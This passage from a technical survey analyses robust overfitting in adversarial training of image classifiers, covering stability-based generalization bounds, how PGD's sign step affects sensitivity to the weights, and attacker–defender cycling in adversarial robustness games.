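They use the construction of Bassily and colleagues with its slopes scaled down from *L* to η. In the part that depends on η, their upper bound grows like *T* and their lower bound like √*T*. After a million steps, these growth rates differ by a factor of a thousand, and they leave this gap unexplained.

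For convex losses, an inequality in their own proof settles the question in favour of √*T*. Suppose the two runs' gradients on a shared example differ by a length *g* greater than η. The inequality guarantees that the step pulls the runs together by a certain amount, and the squared distance then satisfies

$$\delta_{t+1}^2\le\delta_t^2+\alpha^2\big[g^2-2(g-\eta)^2\big]\le\delta_t^2+2\alpha^2\eta^2$$

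because the square bracket is largest at *g* = 2η, where it equals 2η². If *g* is at most η, the increase is at most α²η². As in the bound for general convex losses, it is the squared distance that grows steadily. The gap is therefore at most

$$L\Big(\alpha\eta\sqrt{2T}+\frac{2\alpha LT}{n}\Big)$$

The table gives the bounds on the gap for the running example.

| Bound | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | η = 1 |
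|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss (Bassily and colleagues) | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Approximately smooth (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.4 | 10.4 | 10,000.4 |
| Approximately smooth, squared distances | 0.4 | 0.41 | 14.5 |

Once η exceeds about 0.002, the bound of Xiao and colleagues is weaker than the one that ignores ε. The version with squared distances stays below both and leads to a different practical conclusion, that jumps of 0.001 hardly matter for a convex loss. The kinks do serious damage only if the jumps are comparable in size to the gradients.

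### Inaccurate attacks

All these derivations assume the attack finds the exact worst input, but real attacks only approximate it. To account for this, Xing and colleagues add a term to their bound that is proportional to the attack's error and to the sum of the learning rates, while Xiao and colleagues replace ε with ε plus the largest error. Both conclude that weak attacks lead to worse generalization bounds. Xing and colleagues also report that deep networks generalized better when trained with PGD than with a single-step attack.

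The added term is only part of an upper bound, so a weak attack doesn't have to make training less stable. For example, an attack that always returns the original image may miss the worst input by the full ε, but training with it is ordinary training. For a smooth convex loss, the two runs then stay within the distance Hardt and colleagues proved. The model will not be robust, but its robust loss will be about equally bad on training images and new ones.

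### When to stop, and why averaging helps

A small gap is useless if the model hasn't learned anything, so Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the training error. Let *D* be the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. With a constant learning rate, the total excess over the best achievable robust loss is at most

$$L\eta\alpha T+\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}+\frac{D^2}{\alpha T}+L^2\alpha$$

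The first two terms grow as training continues and the third shrinks. Write *s* for α*T* and *a* for $L\eta+2L^2/n$. The part that depends on training time is *as* + *D*²/*s*, whose derivative is zero when *s* = *D*/√*a*. The best number of steps is therefore

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}}$$

and the bound at that point is $2D\sqrt{L\eta+2L^2/n}+L^2\alpha$.

With the running numbers and *D* = 100, the best stopping time is about 32 epochs for ordinary training and about six when η = 0.001. The difference may explain why adversarial training should stop earlier. But the formula minimizes an upper bound, so the result depends on how tight that bound is. Replacing the first two terms with the version that uses squared distances moves the best time from six epochs back to about 31. Nobody knows *D*, *L* or η for a real network, and Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the stopping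 point with held-out data.

The first two terms depend on the learning rate only through the sum of all its values. Xiao and colleagues apply this to the cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises steadily from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the sum is the same as for a constant rate of α over the same number of steps, so the bound is the same too. According to them, the schedule improves stability only because it usually needs fewer steps.

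They prove a clearer benefit for weight averaging. Suppose each twin run returns the average of all its weights from start to finish. The distance between the two averages is at most the average distance between the runs. If the bound on that distance grows in a straight line from zero, its average over the run is half its final value:

$$\text{gap of the averaged model}\le\Big(\frac{L\eta}{2}+\frac{L^2}{n}\Big)\alpha T$$

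In the example, averaging the weights lowers the bound from 10.4 to 5.2 and leaves the bound on training error unchanged. The bound halves because the average covers the whole run and the distance grows linearly. Averaging only the last fifth of the steps would lower the bound by a tenth. If the distance grew like √*t*, averaging the whole run would lower it by a third. Deep networks are not convex, so the theorem can't guarantee that their averaged weights give a good model.

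### What the experiments test

Xiao and colleagues trained networks with PGD on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. On the first three, they trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs and to 0.001 after 150. On ImageNet, they took a 50-layer network that Mądry's group had already trained and continued training it for 50 epochs. In every case, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising after robust accuracy on the test images had begun to fall.

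A second set of runs matched the theory more closely. These runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (in units of 1/255) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Robust test accuracy fell faster when the budget was larger. The decline was roughly linear in *T* at a budget of 2 and looked more like √*T* at larger budgets. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as agreement with their upper and lower bounds.

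The direction of the trend agrees with the theory. The shapes are weaker evidence, partly because the results have no error bars. The bounds also concern the gap in loss for a convex problem, whereas the experiments measured the accuracy of deep networks. An upper bound on the gap doesn't imply that accuracy must fall, and the lower bound holds for a function constructed to prove it. A larger budget ε also makes the learning problem harder for reasons unrelated to kinks, so a sharper test would change η while holding ε fixed.

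In the first set of runs, robust test accuracy started to fall at around epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut tenfold. The bound does not explain this timing, since each step after the cut can add only a tenth as much to it. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs and fell from the first cut onwards. The gap grew throughout their runs, as the theory allows.

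### Adding the data and the starting point

Wang and colleagues used on-average stability in place of uniform stability, so that their bound could reflect the actual data. For a convex loss, a constant learning rate and a single pass through the data, their bound has the order

$$L\eta\alpha T+\frac{\alpha\sigma LT+\alpha\sqrt{\eta}\,L^{1.5}T+L\sqrt{\alpha rT}}{n}$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradients and *r* is how far the robust loss at the initial weights lies above its minimum.

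Using facts about the data improves only the part of the bound that already shrinks with *n*. The first term is the same as in the bound of Xiao and colleagues, and equals 0.5 for one pass over 50,000 examples with η = 0.001. The starting-point term, with its constant of 4 restored and *r* = 2, is about 0.0025. A better starting point therefore barely changes this bound unless η is tiny. For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature at the start, as Kuzborskij and Lampert's does, but the proof requires a learning rate that falls like 1/*t*.

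Their experiments support the general idea that the data matter. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet with budgets from 0 to 8/255. The robust generalization gap grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255. They then poisoned CIFAR-100 by making small changes to the training and test images that interfere with learning. Stronger poisoning both narrowed the gap and lowered robust test accuracy. A bound that ignores the data can't reflect such a change.

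### Training spread over many machines

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the analysis to a network of *K* agents that each hold *N* examples. Each agent takes an adversarial training step on its own data and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours. For convex losses the gap of every agent is at most

$$2L\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{KN}\Big)\alpha T$$

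This is Xiao and colleagues' bound with *n* replaced by the total number of examples, *KN*. Collaboration reduces the second part of the bound but not the part due to the attack.

They tested the bound with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on artificial data with ten agents and ten examples each. Over 15 trials, the gap grew with both ε and the number of steps. It was smaller when all agents were connected than when they were isolated. The bound doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't include the pattern of connections.

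Hosseini and colleagues assume that each example has a single worst input, which makes the worst-case loss differentiable. In their logistic regression, this is true except where all the weights are zero, so the problem has almost no kinks, yet the gap still grew with ε and *T*. The same trend in a deep network is consistent with kinks, but it isn't good evidence for them.

### How far the assumptions reach

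The assumption of convexity is the most obvious way this analysis departs from real networks. Without it, a step on an example that both runs share can also multiply the distance between them. Xiao and colleagues give a non-convex bound for learning rates of at most 1/(β*t*). For large *n*, the bound is close to *L*(η + 2*L*/*n*)*T*/β. With the same numbers as before and β = 1, it is about 1,040, a hundred times the convex value, even though the learning rate falls far faster than in practice.

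In adversarial training, the bound on the gap grows without limit as *T* increases for flat convex losses, but not if the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction. Each step then also pulls the runs together, and the gap is at most *L*η/γ + 2*L*²/(γ*n*) however long training lasts. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, adds this kind of curvature. For a convex loss, the value of 0.0005 that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments would cap the bound at about 2.1 in the running example, as long as the weights stay in a region where *L* = 1 still holds.

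Some non-convex networks behave like the convex case. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Arora studied networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the function that each hidden unit applies to its input. For training on all examples at once with a constant learning rate and an exact attack, they proved a distance of order α√*T* + α*T*/*n*, without any assumptions about the data.

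However, their bound requires a width of at least $H^2C^4\alpha^2(T+1)^2$, where *C* is the largest length of an input and *H* limits the curvature of the activation function. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, can have a length of about 55. With *H* = 1, α = 0.01 and only 100 steps, the layer would need about 9.6 million units. The bound also doesn't contain ε, so the objection to Xing and colleagues' bound applies here too.

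The constants *L*, β and $L_z$ are also a problem, because they must hold for all weights and inputs, including ones never reached in training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this for $L_z$ and suggest using its local value at the current weights. Many networks, including the kind they trained, also use an activation function with a kink. The loss of these networks is not smooth even in ordinary training, so the contrast between smooth ordinary training and kinked adversarial training is less clear than in the theorems.

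*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places the conditions on the network's outputs instead of on the loss. In this version, the constant that plays the role of η has a part that remains when ε is zero, so the bound no longer reduces to the one for ordinary training. In the paper's benchmark of 229 models, adversarial training had larger generalization gaps than methods that train on random perturbations. This is the direction the theory predicts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of kinks.

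None of these bounds predicts a network's robust accuracy. That would require values for *L*, β and $L_z$, and the results are sensitive to their inputs. In the running example, raising η from 0.001 to 1 increases the bound of Xiao and colleagues from 10.4 to more than 10,000. The formula for η is also pessimistic, because it allows the attacked image to move across the whole permitted range, a distance of 2ε, after the slightest change in the weights. Tian and Mao drop this assumption and instead consider how far the output of a particular attack moves when the weights change. They call this the attack's expansiveness.

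## How the sign step in the attack makes training more sensitive

Xiao and colleagues' analysis assigns the same η to every attack with the same budget, even one that returns each image unchanged. Tian and Mao object that this can't explain why different attacks lead to different generalization gaps. They base their own analysis on expansiveness and conclude that the sign function in PGD is to blame.

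### Separate attacks for training and testing

Tian and Mao treat an attack as a function that takes an image, its label and the model's weights, and returns an altered image. The training attack, π, produces the images used for each weight update. The test attack, *J*, produces the images on which researchers measure the loss, for both the training set and the test set. This measured loss is the ordinary loss if *J* leaves every image unchanged, and the worst-case loss if *J* always finds the worst input.

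Training and testing can also use the same imperfect attack. In Tian and Mao's example, a model trained with three-step PGD remained vulnerable to three-step PGD on test images. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, argues that theories assuming an exact attack can't fully explain this result, because there is no reason to think three steps find the worst input.

### Expansiveness

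The expansiveness of an attack is the largest distance its output can move per unit of change in the weights:

$$q_c(J)=\sup_{x,y}\;\sup_{\|\theta-\theta'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;y,\theta)-J(x;y,\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}$$

The threshold *c* excludes pairs of weights that are extremely close together, which Tian and Mao say do not arise in practice. Without this threshold, the ratio would be infinite for any attack whose output can jump. Two altered copies of an image are never more than 2ε√*d* apart, where *d* is the number of pixel values, so the threshold keeps the ratio to at most 2ε√*d*/*c*.

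The sign function can turn a tiny change in the weights into a large change in the altered image. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel value is +0.0001 under one set of weights and −0.0001 under another. FGSM raises the value by ε in the first case and lowers it by ε in the second. The two altered images then differ by 2ε at that pixel, or 16 levels when ε is 8/255, although the slopes are almost equal. If this happened to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the altered images would be 2ε√3,072 apart, or about 3.48. That is about 3,480 times the distance between the weights if they are 0.001 apart, and about 3.48 million times if they are a millionth apart.

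A smoother step keeps the ratio down. Tian and Mao replace the sign with tanh(γ*x*), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope γ at zero. They also try the raw gradient, with no sign function at all. They prove a limit on the expansiveness of PGD with any such step. If the image gradient changes at a rate of at most 1 with both the weights and the image, the limit for *K* steps of size λ is

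$$q\le(1+\lambda a)^K-1$$

where *a* is the steepest slope of the step function. For ten steps of 2/255, this gives 0.08 for the raw gradient (*a* = 1) and 1.13 for tanh with γ = 10. With γ = 100,000 it exceeds 10²⁸, so only the limit 2ε√*d*/*c* is of any use.

Fewer steps also lower the limit. With γ = 10, going from ten steps to three reduces it from 1.13 to 0.25. Tian notes, however, that an attack with fewer steps may end further from the worst input, so the model may generalize better but be less robust.

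### How expansiveness separates two runs

Take twin runs as in the argument of Hardt and colleagues, with a convex loss and a learning rate α of at most 1/β. On a shared example, the runs would not move apart if they trained on the same altered image. They train on different ones, which are at most *q* times as far apart as the weights, where *q* is the expansiveness of π. The gradient changes with the input at a rate of at most $L_z$, so the distance between the runs satisfies

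$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}]\le(1+\alpha L_zq)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]+\frac{2\alpha L}{n}$$

In Xiao and colleagues' bound, a shared example can add αη to the distance however close the runs are. Here it adds an amount proportional to the distance that already exists. The runs therefore can't separate until the differing example comes up, and all later separation grows from that event. This puts a factor of 1/*n* in front of the whole bound:

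$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_T]\le\frac{2L}{nL_zq}\Big[(1+\alpha L_zq)^T-1\Big]$$

The growth compounds, so the bound is very sensitive to *q*. In the running example, the bound is 0.4 for ordinary training, 0.69 if $L_zq$ = 0.0001, and about 880 if $L_zq$ = 0.001.

The bound can grow with the dataset despite its factor of 1/*n*, which Tian and Mao present as an advantage over earlier bounds. If the dataset doubles and training still lasts 20 epochs, the bound for $L_zq$ = 0.0001 rises from 0.69 to 1.28. Sign-based training has a further difficulty, since *q* is finite only because of the threshold *c*. The proof sets *c* to the smallest non-zero distance that ever occurs between the runs, and nothing prevents this distance from shrinking as the dataset grows.

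If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction and $L_zq$ is below μ/2, the distance stays below $4L/[n(\mu-2L_zq)]$ however long training lasts. With a convex loss, a weight decay of 0.0005 and $L_zq$ = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.27.

For non-convex losses, Tian and Mao's published bound allows the distance to double at every step even in ordinary training, partly because it replaces each learning rate with the largest permitted value, 1/β. With *L* = β = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound passes 80 after only 20 updates, so it can't serve as a numerical prediction for a deep network.

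### When the bound shrinks with more data

The test attack matters as well, because two trained models that are close together may face different altered images. Let *M* be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input. If the expansiveness of *J* is at most $q_J$ even without a threshold, the gap is at most

$$(L+Mq_J)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_T]$$

This shrinks like 1/*n* when the number of steps and *q* are fixed. It covers tests on unaltered images, for which $q_J$ is zero, and tests that use PGD with a smooth step.

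No finite $q_J$ exists for sign-based PGD, so Tian and Mao divide the possible outcomes at a threshold that shrinks like 1/√*n*. The contribution from models further apart than the threshold vanishes as *n* grows. For models closer than the threshold, the proof has to allow for altered images that are the full 2ε√*d* apart, and it can't show that such close pairs are rare. The bound therefore tends to a constant,

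$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{B}\Big)\,M\cdot2\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

where δ is the argument stability of the training method and *B* is a limit on the distance between the two models. On CIFAR-10 with *M* = 1, the constant can be as high as 3.48.

Tian and Mao interpret this as an intrinsic difficulty of generalizing under sign-based PGD, though they accept that the true gap may still vanish. The evidence for this is weak. Two altered copies of an image can't be more than 3.48 apart anyway, so the constant adds little information beyond the definition of the budget. The constant also rises as training becomes more stable. With a learning rate of zero, the expected gap is zero, but the formula still gives the full 3.48.

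They also argue for a 1/*n* rate when the mean squared distance between the models falls quickly with *n*. The proof sets the threshold by subtracting a small margin from the mean distance. But under that assumption, the mean falls faster than the margin, so the threshold becomes negative for large *n* and the argument fails.

### Replacing the sign with a smoother step

To test the theory, Tian and Mao trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, varying only the attack's step function. The budget was 8/255 and the step size 2/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. They measured error on training and test images that were unaltered, perturbed by the training attack, or perturbed by sign-based PGD.

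Lower values of γ gave smaller generalization gaps in all three conditions. With γ = 100,000, which is practically the sign function, test error under the training attack began to rise after epoch 100 while training error kept falling, the usual pattern of robust overfitting. With γ = 10, test error did not rise. The raw gradient also kept the gap small throughout training. Tian and Mao found similar trends for γ on SVHN and on CIFAR-100, where they used a larger network.

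Error on unaltered test images also fell as γ decreased. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, and Tian and Mao suggest that this drop in accuracy may be a side effect of the sign step.

The models trained with a small γ or with the raw gradient had smaller gaps, but they remained vulnerable to sign-based PGD, even on the images they had trained on. Their gap under that attack was small because they did badly on both training images and new ones.

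A smaller γ also weakens the training attack, which complicates the explanation. The table shows one pixel value over all ten steps of the attack. Its slope stays at 0.0001 throughout, or at −0.0001 under a second set of weights.

| Step function | Change to the pixel (levels) | Difference between the two attacks (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 8 | 16 |
| tanh, γ = 100,000 | 8 | 16 |
| tanh, γ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
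| Raw gradient | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The smoother steps make the attack less sensitive to the weights, but they also barely change such a pixel. If most slopes are this small, training with the smoother steps is close to ordinary training, which generalizes well but gives little robustness. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 has a test error of only about 4% when training error is nearly zero. Wang and colleagues found a large robust gap even with a budget of 2/255, so moderately weakening the attack doesn't close the gap. But 2/255 is still a hundred times the change in the table for γ = 10. A cleaner test would compare attacks that raise the loss equally but differ in expansiveness.

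### Steps for other norms

The sign step is the best possible step if the loss is linear and each pixel value may move by at most λ. Other limits on the size of a step lead to other best steps. Tian and Mao limit the *p*-norm of the step, $(\sum_i|v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is the ordinary length for *p* = 2 and approaches the largest single change as *p* grows. For an image gradient *g*, the best direction is

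$$G_p(g)_i=\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{r-1}}{\|g\|_r^{\,r-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1r=1$$

With *p* = ∞ this is the sign function. With *p* = 2 it is the gradient scaled to length 1, and with *p* = 1 it changes only the pixel value with the steepest slope.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used values of *p* from 1 to 8 and kept the total budget of 8/255 per pixel value. Larger values of *p* tended to give larger gaps, and nearly all values from 1.3 upwards gave gaps of more than 30 percentage points. Test error rose late in training for *p* = 2 and *p* = 6, but not for *p* = 1. The models again made more errors under sign-based PGD than under their own training attack, even on training images. So removing the sign function's flat ±1 output is not enough to prevent overfitting.

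Tian and Mao attribute the trend to how abruptly $G_p$ can change. They prove that, for gradients whose entries are all at least 0.0001 in size, the maximum rate of change of $G_p$ is at least 3.3 for *p* = 1, 180 for *p* = 2 and 10,000 for *p* = ∞. But they also used larger steps for smaller *p*, so that the sets of allowed steps had equal volume. By their formula, the step is about 1,130 times as large as the sign step for *p* = 1 and about 27 times as large for *p* = 2. Expansiveness depends on the step size multiplied by the rate of change. Measured in units of the sign step's size, the proven minimum for this product is about 3,700 for *p* = 1, 4,800 for *p* = 2 and 10,000 for *p* = ∞. The difference between the first two is too small to explain why *p* = 1 behaves so differently from *p* = 2.

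A simpler explanation is that the attack is weak. With *p* = 1, ten steps can change at most ten of an image's 3,072 values.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found a similar trade-off when they used this family of steps for single-step training on CIFAR-10. With *p* at 32 or more, the models were more robust at first but later collapsed. Lower values prevented the collapse but gave less robustness. In their version, *p* also sets the shape of the budget. With ε = 8/255, the longest allowed change to an image has length 0.03 for *p* = 2 and 1.74 for *p* = ∞, so attack strength and sensitivity again vary together.

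### Is the sign step the cause?

Tian and Mao say the main limitation of their work is that an upper bound may not explain poor generalization, but they argue that their experiments address this limitation. The experiments show that the choice of training attack affects the generalization gap, but they measure error rates, not how far the altered images move.

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring that movement. During single-step training on CIFAR-10, they compared the changes that the attack made to the same batch of images in consecutive epochs. The difference jumped when robustness collapsed. Setting the smallest 35% of the slopes to zero before taking the sign prevented both the jump and the collapse.

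However, robust test accuracy still declined gradually when training continued after a cut in the learning rate. Sign flips in tiny slopes are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of overfitting. The sign function could still contribute to the decline, because Golgooni and colleagues applied it to the remaining slopes. A pixel still switches between no step and a full one when its slope crosses the cut-off.

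The sign function also can't explain the timing by itself, since it is the same before and after epoch 100. Tian and Mao (2023) looked for something that does change. They saved the model at several points during adversarial training and used each saved model to attack all the training and test images. They then trained a new network on each fixed set of altered training images, with no further attacks. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' error on the matching test images rose from 3.6% for the model saved at epoch 80 to 23.89% for the one saved at epoch 120, averaged over five seeds. The altered images had become harder to learn from at about the time the robust gap widened.

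*Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao, 2025) links this change to "local dispersion", which measures how widely an attack scatters slightly different copies of the same image. Dispersion increased during training, along with robust overfitting. But dispersion describes sensitivity to the image, while expansiveness describes sensitivity to the weights, so an increase in dispersion doesn't establish an increase in expansiveness.

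## When attacker and defender cycle without settling

Attacks and weight updates respond to each other, so training can cycle, changing the model repeatedly without making it more robust. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen even with a linear classifier. The proof assumes that training fits each attack completely before the next one starts, which is not how people usually train deep networks.

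### Adversarial training as a game

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain equals the other's loss. Adversarial training is zero-sum because the defender chooses weights to lower the loss and the attacker tries to raise that same loss. A best response is a move that is optimal against the opponent's latest move. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

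An exact attack is a best response to the current weights. Training to completion on the attacked images is a best response to that attack. If the attacker and defender alternate these responses and their moves stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium. But their moves may never stop changing, even if an equilibrium exists.

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each of 80 rounds, they attacked the current network with FGSM, then retrained it on an equal mixture of attacked and unaltered images. The table shows test error in per cent for an attack budget of 0.2, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

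| Network | Attack from round 1 | Attack from round 2 | Attack from round 80 | New attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 6.7 | 81.6 |
| After round 2 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 84.0 |
| After round 80 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 13.1 |

Retraining against the attack from round 2 removed almost all of the protection against the attack from round 1. This loss of protection was much smaller by round 80, so the repeated retraining made some progress. But with a budget of 0.4, the network from round 80 still had an error of 68.8% under the attack from round 1.

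### A game that spirals outwards

A game with two numbers shows how such cycles arise. One player chooses *x* between −10 and 10 to maximize the product *xy*, and the other chooses *y* from the same range to minimize it. The point *x* = *y* = 0 is an equilibrium, because the product stays at zero if only one player moves.

Suppose *y* starts at 1. The best response is *x* = 10, and the best response to that is *y* = −10. Then *x* moves to −10, *y* to 10 and *x* back to 10. The players repeat these moves forever and never get closer to zero.

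Small steps don't necessarily help. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, analyse what happens if both players take gradient steps of size Δ at the same time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\Delta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\Delta x_t$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\Delta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + Δ²). With Δ = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step and 145-fold over 1,000 steps, unless the players reach the limits first. A smaller Δ slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. If the *y* player instead waits to see the new *x*, the spiral becomes a closed loop, and the players still don't settle.

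The outcome is different if *x* is always a best response and only *y* takes small steps. With Δ = 0.01 and *y* starting at 1, the best response is *x* = 10, so *y* falls by 0.1 per step. After ten steps *y* is close to zero, and it then stays within 0.1 of zero because *x* changes sign whenever *y* does. This version most resembles ordinary adversarial training, in which a strong attack precedes each small weight update.

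### Why the linear classifier keeps changing

Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier with features $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. Its predicted label is the sign of its score. Feature *i* has mean $\mu_i$ in class 1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class.

Training minimizes the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* × score), plus a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The hinge loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

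The worst attack shifts feature *i* by $-y\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$, the same amount for every example in a class. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the size of its mean is at most ε. The attack can cancel or reverse such a feature's average relationship with the label.

In this example, a weak feature has a mean of 0.01 in class 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.02. The table shows class 1, and class −1 is its mirror image.

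| Round | Weight before the attack | Shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

Each attack starts from the original data, so the mean in round 2 is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

To show why the weight changes sign, suppose that the mean after the attack is −0.01 but the best weight is still positive.

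1. In both classes, the feature then moves the score towards the wrong label on average.
2. The hinge loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others. Replacing the feature's contribution to the score with its average therefore can't raise the expected loss.
3. This average contribution is harmful, so removing it can't raise the expected loss either.
4. Setting the weight to zero therefore gives a loss at least as low and a smaller penalty, so the positive weight was not the best one.

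The same argument with the signs reversed covers round 2. It doesn't rule out a retrained weight of exactly zero, so a separate argument is needed to show that the weights on weak features aren't all zero.

Balcan and colleagues add a strong feature that equals the correct label with probability *p* and the opposite label otherwise. They prove that the weak features keep a substantial share of the weight in every round if there are enough of them, their variances are bounded, λ is large enough and ε is more than twice each weak feature's mean. Under this last condition, the attack reverses the sign of each weak feature's mean and moves it further from zero, so the feature is at least as informative as before but indicates the opposite label.

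A weight that changes sign or drops to zero must move by at least its own size. This gives

$$\|w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\|^2\ge\sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

where *t* counts the rounds. The right-hand side doesn't shrink to zero, so the weights never converge.

### The equilibrium that the rounds miss

The game does have an equilibrium. In the example, the attacker shifts the weak feature by −0.01 in class 1 and +0.01 in class −1, making its mean zero in both classes. The defender's best response is then to give the feature zero weight. With that weight, no shift of the feature affects the loss, so the attacker can't gain by changing the shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same weights, with zero on all non-robust features.

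This attack uses only half of the budget. It is also hard to find when the attacker and defender take turns. Every shift works equally well against a zero weight, so the attacker has no reason to choose −0.01 over −0.02 or no shift at all.

The defender can still find the equilibrium weights without finding the equilibrium attack. The formula for the worst attack is known, so one can put it into the loss and minimize the result directly:

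$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-y\sum_i w_ix_i+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

Each unit of positive weight on the weak feature moves the average score 0.01 towards the correct label but lets the attack move it 0.02 the other way, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that the solution to this joint problem always gives zero weight to non-robust features.

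### Tests on synthetic data and digits

Balcan and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 2,000 features, using 10,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. The strong feature was correct 70% of the time. The weak features each had a mean and standard deviation of 0.01, and the budget was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. Solving the joint problem gave 70% on both, which is what the strong feature achieves alone. The budget is exactly twice the weak features' means, which is on the boundary of the theorem's condition and so does not satisfy it.

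The classifier got 100% of unaltered examples right because its weights on the weak features did not all change sign together. In round 50, some of these weights were positive and others negative, and the positive ones were larger. A classifier with all of them reversed should get unaltered examples wrong.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce both numbers. Ignore the strong feature, and suppose that 1,000 weak features have a mean of 0.03 after the attack and another 1,000 have a mean of −0.01. Suppose also that training gives each feature a weight equal to this mean. For an unaltered example of class 1, the average score is

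$$1000(0.03)(0.01)-1000(0.01)(0.01)=0.2$$

which is on the correct side. A new attack lowers the score by 0.02 times the total size of the weights, which is 40. The score falls by 0.8 to −0.6, which is on the wrong side. The score's standard deviation is only 0.01, so practically every example is right without an attack and wrong with one.

In the next round the two groups swap places. Every weight changes sign, but both accuracies stay the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the cycle.

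The second test used the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 8,000 training images, 1,500 test images and a linear classifier. Both methods made five weight updates in each of 50 rounds. With a budget of 64/255, the joint method reached a robust accuracy of about 80% by round 10, compared with about 20% for alternating training. The alternating method's weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round. With a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% for the joint method and 0% for alternating training. At 128/255, it was 0% for both.

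### One update per attack

The gap disappeared when Balcan and colleagues made only one weight update per attack. The robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 points lower with two updates than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. More updates slightly improved the joint method.

They call the match at one update surprising, but it follows from the gradients. For an example with a positive hinge loss, the slope with respect to $w_i$ is

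$$-yx_i+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$$

whether one holds the attacked example fixed or differentiates the joint loss. This is the linear case of Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues used to justify their shortcut. With one update per attack, the two methods therefore take the same step. They diverge only when a later update uses an attack on weights that have since changed sign.

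In the example with the weak feature, suppose the learning rate is 0.01, every example has a positive hinge loss and the penalty is negligible. A positive weight then falls by 0.0001 per update and a negative one rises by 0.0003. After reaching zero, the weight stays within 0.0003 of it. If training made hundreds of updates per attack, the weight would keep moving in the same direction long after crossing zero.

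Hamm and Mehra also compared full retraining with a gradual method that alternated between an attack and a small update. Under a new attack with a budget of 0.2, the gradual method had an error of 2.6%, compared with 13.1% after 80 rounds of retraining. It had lower error at three of the four budgets they tried, but slightly higher error at 0.4.

The theorem of Balcan and colleagues shows what can go wrong when training fits an old attack too closely. Deep networks usually get one update per attack, so the theorem does not explain swings in their robustness well. Large learning rates can cause oscillation in another way, even when the attack is exact and part of the loss.

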